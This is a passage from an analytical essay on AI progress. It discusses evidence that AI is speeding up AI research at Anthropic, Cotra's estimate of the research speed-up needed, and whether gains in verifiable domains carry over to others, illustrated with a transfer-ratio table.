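The actual speed-up seems to be larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Outsiders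 can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be for overall progress to double. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. AI research speeds up only the algorithms, so they have to improve more than twice as fast. If algorithms normally account for 60% of progress, for instance, they have to contribute 160% instead, which is 2.7 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
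2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. She assumes that the two are about equally important, so that four times as much labour only doubles the rate of discovery. Algorithms that improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore require 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace for several months, she thinks the figure may have to be about 10.

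Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's answer. She regards the number as very uncertain, and the second step depends heavily on the assumption about labour and computing power.

A tenfold speed-up means researchers can do at most a tenth of the original work at their old speed. That is hard to reconcile with METR's staff finding no AI-designed evaluation useful, or with the 25% success rate at OpenAI. AI may help researchers make decisions faster even when they can't leave those decisions to it. Researchers may also run so many experiments that choosing them well matters less, although this requires a lot of computing power.

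In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people one of two models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight. This is good evidence that the newer model helps more with this task, but a script's running time is very easy to measure, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also help someone decide which script was worth writing.

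The doubling at Anthropic may apply to fewer domains than it seems to. METR's published measure was an internal version of Epoch's capability index, and the public version consists largely of maths and programming. If the internal one does too, AI could be speeding up progress most in those domains, where it was already strong.

### Spillover or more training data

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner asks where else developers can grade answers automatically, and how far gains in the graded areas carry over to other areas. The first question is about domain-by-domain training, and the second is about transfer.

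Automatic grading can work even when a task has no single right answer. For example, many different poems could meet the same fixed constraints, and a program can easily check whether a given poem does. Conversely, whether a chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but someone has to run an experiment to find out. Developers can also have a language model do the grading, although its judgement may be poor. Toner notes that people who can't design a logo can still recognise a good one, so a model may be able to judge work it couldn't produce.

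Toner thinks there is clearly some spillover. Reasoning models learn general habits, such as noticing mistakes and going back, as the model trained on Countdown did.

Individual products are harder to interpret. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that researches questions on the web, did well at a task far from maths and code after reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Toner couldn't tell how many of these tasks OpenAI had used. A huge number would make Deep Research an example of domain-by-domain training. But a small number may have been enough if training in maths and code had already made the underlying model better at learning.

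She guesses that automatic grading will extend to a few more domains, and that elsewhere a few hundred or a few thousand hand-picked examples per domain will be enough. In the earlier ten-domain cost model, this would lower the cost of training in each domain.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more sceptical. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he observes that developers pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people don't have to rehearse every program they might use before they start a job. He also describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thinks this misses the problem, because each laboratory prepares its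 slides differently and has many other small tasks, and training a model for each one would never be worthwhile.

How much developers spend, and on what, affects the strength of this argument. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies that sell environments. A working copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. A hundred copies cost only about $2 million, and a developer can reuse them for later models, so they may be worth buying even if transfer is strong.

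Spending on experts is more informative. Developers hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals through contractor firms to write tasks, solutions and marking schemes. Kourabi and Patel estimate that one such firm, Surge, has annual revenue of close to $1 billion. This is roughly what we would expect if each profession needed its own training. But demand is highest for coding environments, even though coding is already one of the things models do best. Developers evidently buy training data where better performance is valuable, as well as where models are weak.

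Dwarkesh Patel's other argument is harder to answer this way. Some people expect developers to build an automated AI researcher first and have it discover how to make models learn as flexibly as people do. Such a researcher wouldn't need to make consultants' slides, so Patel takes the money spent on training such skills as a sign that developers expect models to keep generalising poorly. But developers also want revenue in the meantime, and a model that makes good slides can bring it in whatever they expect models to be capable of in five years.

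He considers the reply that it is more efficient to teach a skill once during training than to have every copy learn it on the job. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge of one particular company. A commenter on the essay suggests that a large group of AI agents could solve this problem by noticing which skill they lacked, building environments to practise it and training in them. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies, they could still learn faster. This is domain-by-domain training with AI systems as the developers. The commenter makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to practise in a thousand different wars.

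There are also early signs that models can learn from practice after training. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. A game has fixed rules and quick results, so it is easier to learn from than a biologist's slides. Patel had expected such gradual progress, and thought models could take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

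Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, spillover from verifiable to open-ended tasks is incomplete, but not necessarily zero. For example, if training raised a model's score by 20 points on verifiable tasks and, through transfer alone, by 5 on open-ended ones, the gap would grow by 15 points even with a transfer ratio of 0.25.

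METR's evaluation-design task is some evidence that AI is making at least a little progress on open-ended work, and the forecasting results show that a gap can close within about a year. Neither shows that the gap is shrinking overall, and without a common scale it's not clear what would. Kapoor and his colleagues also argue that AI's effects on society will be limited more by how slowly people and organisations adapt than by what AI can do. That could be true even if transfer were perfect.

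### Different training, same scores

Suppose the leading models gain 20 points in maths and 10 in law over a year. In the table, direct training in each domain raises the score in that domain, and a fraction of that gain, called the transfer ratio, carries over to the other domain. All three rows produce these same gains.

| Transfer ratio | Gain from direct training in maths | Gain from direct training in law |
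| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 18.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 |

In the first row, law improved only because someone trained the model in law. In the last row, the model had no training in law, and the whole gain came from maths. There are two scores and three unknowns, so we can't tell from the scores alone which row is right. Adding more domains makes this worse, because each one adds a single score but also an unknown amount of direct training and its own transfer ratios. The same problem makes it hard to tell Epoch's deep world from its contingent one.

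The timing of score increases is limited evidence of whether training in one domain improves another. Epoch points out that, around the time reasoning models appeared, developers began to use more reinforcement learning and to let models do more computation before they answered. The extra computation can raise scores in several domains even if training in one doesn't improve another. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built its main models on the same pretrained base for 18 months, which suggests that post-training produced most of the gains in that period. But OpenAI also pools data from different projects to train later models, so even its own staff might struggle to tell which data improved which ability.

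A developer could test for transfer by leaving every legal task out of one training run and comparing the result with an otherwise identical run that included them. This would be very expensive for a leading model. Publishing the date on which each domain entered training would be much cheaper. For example, if a model had improved sharply at accountancy before its developer bought any accountancy tasks, that would be fairly good evidence of transfer, provided the developer hadn't also changed the pretraining text or the time allowed for thinking.
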